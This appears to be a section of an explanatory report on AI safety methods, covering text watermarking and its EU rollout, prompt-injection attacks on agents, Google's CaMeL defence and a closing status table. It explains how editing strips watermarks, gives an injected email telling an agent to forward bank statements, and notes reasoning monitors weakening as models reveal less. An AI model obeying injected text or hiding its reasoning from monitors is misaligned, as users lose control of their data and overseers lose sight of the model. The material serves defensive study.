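A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then draws one at random. Google's SynthID-Text replaces part of that randomness with a secret key. In a simplified version, the key and the previous four tokens determine whether each possible next token gets a 0 or a 1. The software draws two candidates from the model's probabilities and keeps the one with a 1, or either one if they tie. Averaged over all possible keys, every token keeps its original probability, so the wording should be no worse.

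Ordinary text has a 1 on about half its tokens. In watermarked text, two different candidates give a 1 three times in four, so the expected share is

s = 1/2 + (1 − c) / 4

where c is the chance that both draws produce the same token. If a detector may wrongly flag 1% of ordinary texts, it would perform roughly as follows on 200 tokens:

| Text | Expected share of 1s | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
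| Flexible wording (c = 0.5) | 62.5% | 89% |
| Predictable wording, such as a calculation (c = 0.9) | 52.5% | 5% |
| Flexible wording, with a quarter of the tokens changed | 53.0% | 7% |

Editing does so much damage because a token keeps its mark only if it and the four tokens before it are unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the tokens keep their mark. The real system runs many such rounds for each token and detects more, but it has the same weaknesses.

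Watermarking text doesn't need much computation, but two companies with working methods made opposite decisions about whether to release them. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had kept a watermarking tool unreleased for about a year after it was ready. In a company survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it watermarked text and a rival didn't. OpenAI also worried that people could easily remove the mark and that detection might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language.

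Two months later, Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text in *Nature* and released the code. Google had tested it on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no meaningful difference in how users rated marked and unmarked answers. OpenAI's fear could still be right, because Google tested whether people noticed a difference in quality, while OpenAI had surveyed people about how they would react to being detectable. Students who are happy with the quality of a watermarked essay may still object once their teachers can detect the watermark.

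Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has since removed most of the choice by requiring providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems that reached the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply at once, and older ones by 2 December. The law firm Cobalt reports that the Commission published a code of practice in June and guidelines in July. Companies don't have to sign the code, but it serves as a reference for showing that they comply.

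Anthropic signed it and began marking Claude's text and images for users worldwide, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Verge reported that Claude's text watermark is based on SynthID, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Some people complained that watermarks make AI writing worse, but experts rejected this claim in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

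In October, OpenAI announced that it would add a text watermark called textGrain to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex over the following weeks, but only in the EU, where the law applies. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes this as a phased response to the Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default.

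The company's test results support the caution about accuracy. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. It did much worse on mathematics, as the formula would predict. With a 1% false-alarm rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly suspect about 100 students. OpenAI gives the detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, so few users have reason to worry about it for now.

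The two rollouts fit the earlier argument that a rule applying to everyone removes the penalty for acting first. OpenAI adopted the watermark in Europe after withholding it for years, but left it off by default elsewhere. It says starting in one region gives it room to learn, which may also be true. Anthropic accepted the risk worldwide, so the fear of losing users did not make adoption impossible.

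### Agents that keep untrusted text from steering actions

An AI agent that reads email or web pages may come across instructions its user never gave, such as a line in a message telling it to forward the user's bank statements. This attack is called prompt injection. Labs mostly train their models to ignore such instructions and add classifiers to detect them, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent still succeeded about 1% of the time in its tests, which it called a meaningful risk.

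*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents a different approach called CaMeL. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice.

1. A planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
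2. A second model reads the email and extracts the two values. It has no access to tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from. Before each action, it checks that record against a security policy.

If the email contains an instruction to forward bank statements, the instruction has no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that wrote it never received the email. An attacker could still replace the account number, so the policy has to cover that, for instance by requiring the user's approval before a payment to an account that came from an email.

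The guarantee comes from the program and the interpreter, so it holds even if the attacker completely fools the second model. That makes CaMeL unusual among published defences, many of which failed once testers adapted to them. But the guarantee covers only actions, so a hostile email can still produce a false summary. A policy also protects only against what its author anticipated.

On AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as managing email and bank accounts, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Some tasks don't suit the design at all. If a user says "do what Anna's email asks", the planner would have to read the email to write the program, and CaMeL forbids that.

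CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as a standard agent. In Leike's terms, that is a performance tax of at least 170%, because CaMeL still completed fewer tasks than the undefended agent even with the extra computation. Someone must also write policies for every tool, which adds to the development tax. If those policies require approval too often, users will start clicking "yes" without reading.

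In December 2025, Google described safeguards for AI agents in its Chrome browser that it said were partly inspired by CaMeL. They include a separate model that can veto an agent's proposed action. This model sees only a description of the action and none of the untrusted web content, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. The veto model can misjudge an action, so Chrome lacks CaMeL's guarantee, but in exchange its agent can change its plan as it reads. There is no public evidence that any lab uses the full CaMeL design in a product.

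### Where the methods stood in December 2026

Labs don't disclose everything they run, so "no public evidence" in this table does not mean that a method is unused.

| Method | Main barrier | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | People can't reliably judge the hardest answers | Standard practice since InstructGPT and ChatGPT |
| Direct preference optimisation | Learns from a fixed set of answers | Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024; no public evidence of its role in the newest OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models |
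| AI feedback | Depends on the judgement of the model giving it | Anthropic introduced it in 2022 and has kept developing training from written principles; current recipes are not public |
| Debate | Expensive verdicts, and little proof that training on them improves a model | No public evidence of use in training any lab's products; OpenAI has used single AI critics |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Restricts training, and newer models reveal less | OpenAI still relied on it in November 2026, but it is becoming less dependable |
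| Text watermarking | Fear of losing users to rivals that don't mark text | Anthropic marks text worldwide; OpenAI announced it for the EU and leaves it optional for API customers; Google has used it in Gemini |
| CaMeL | Fewer completed tasks, nearly three times the tokens, and policies to write | Chrome uses a looser design it partly inspired; no public evidence of the full version in a product |
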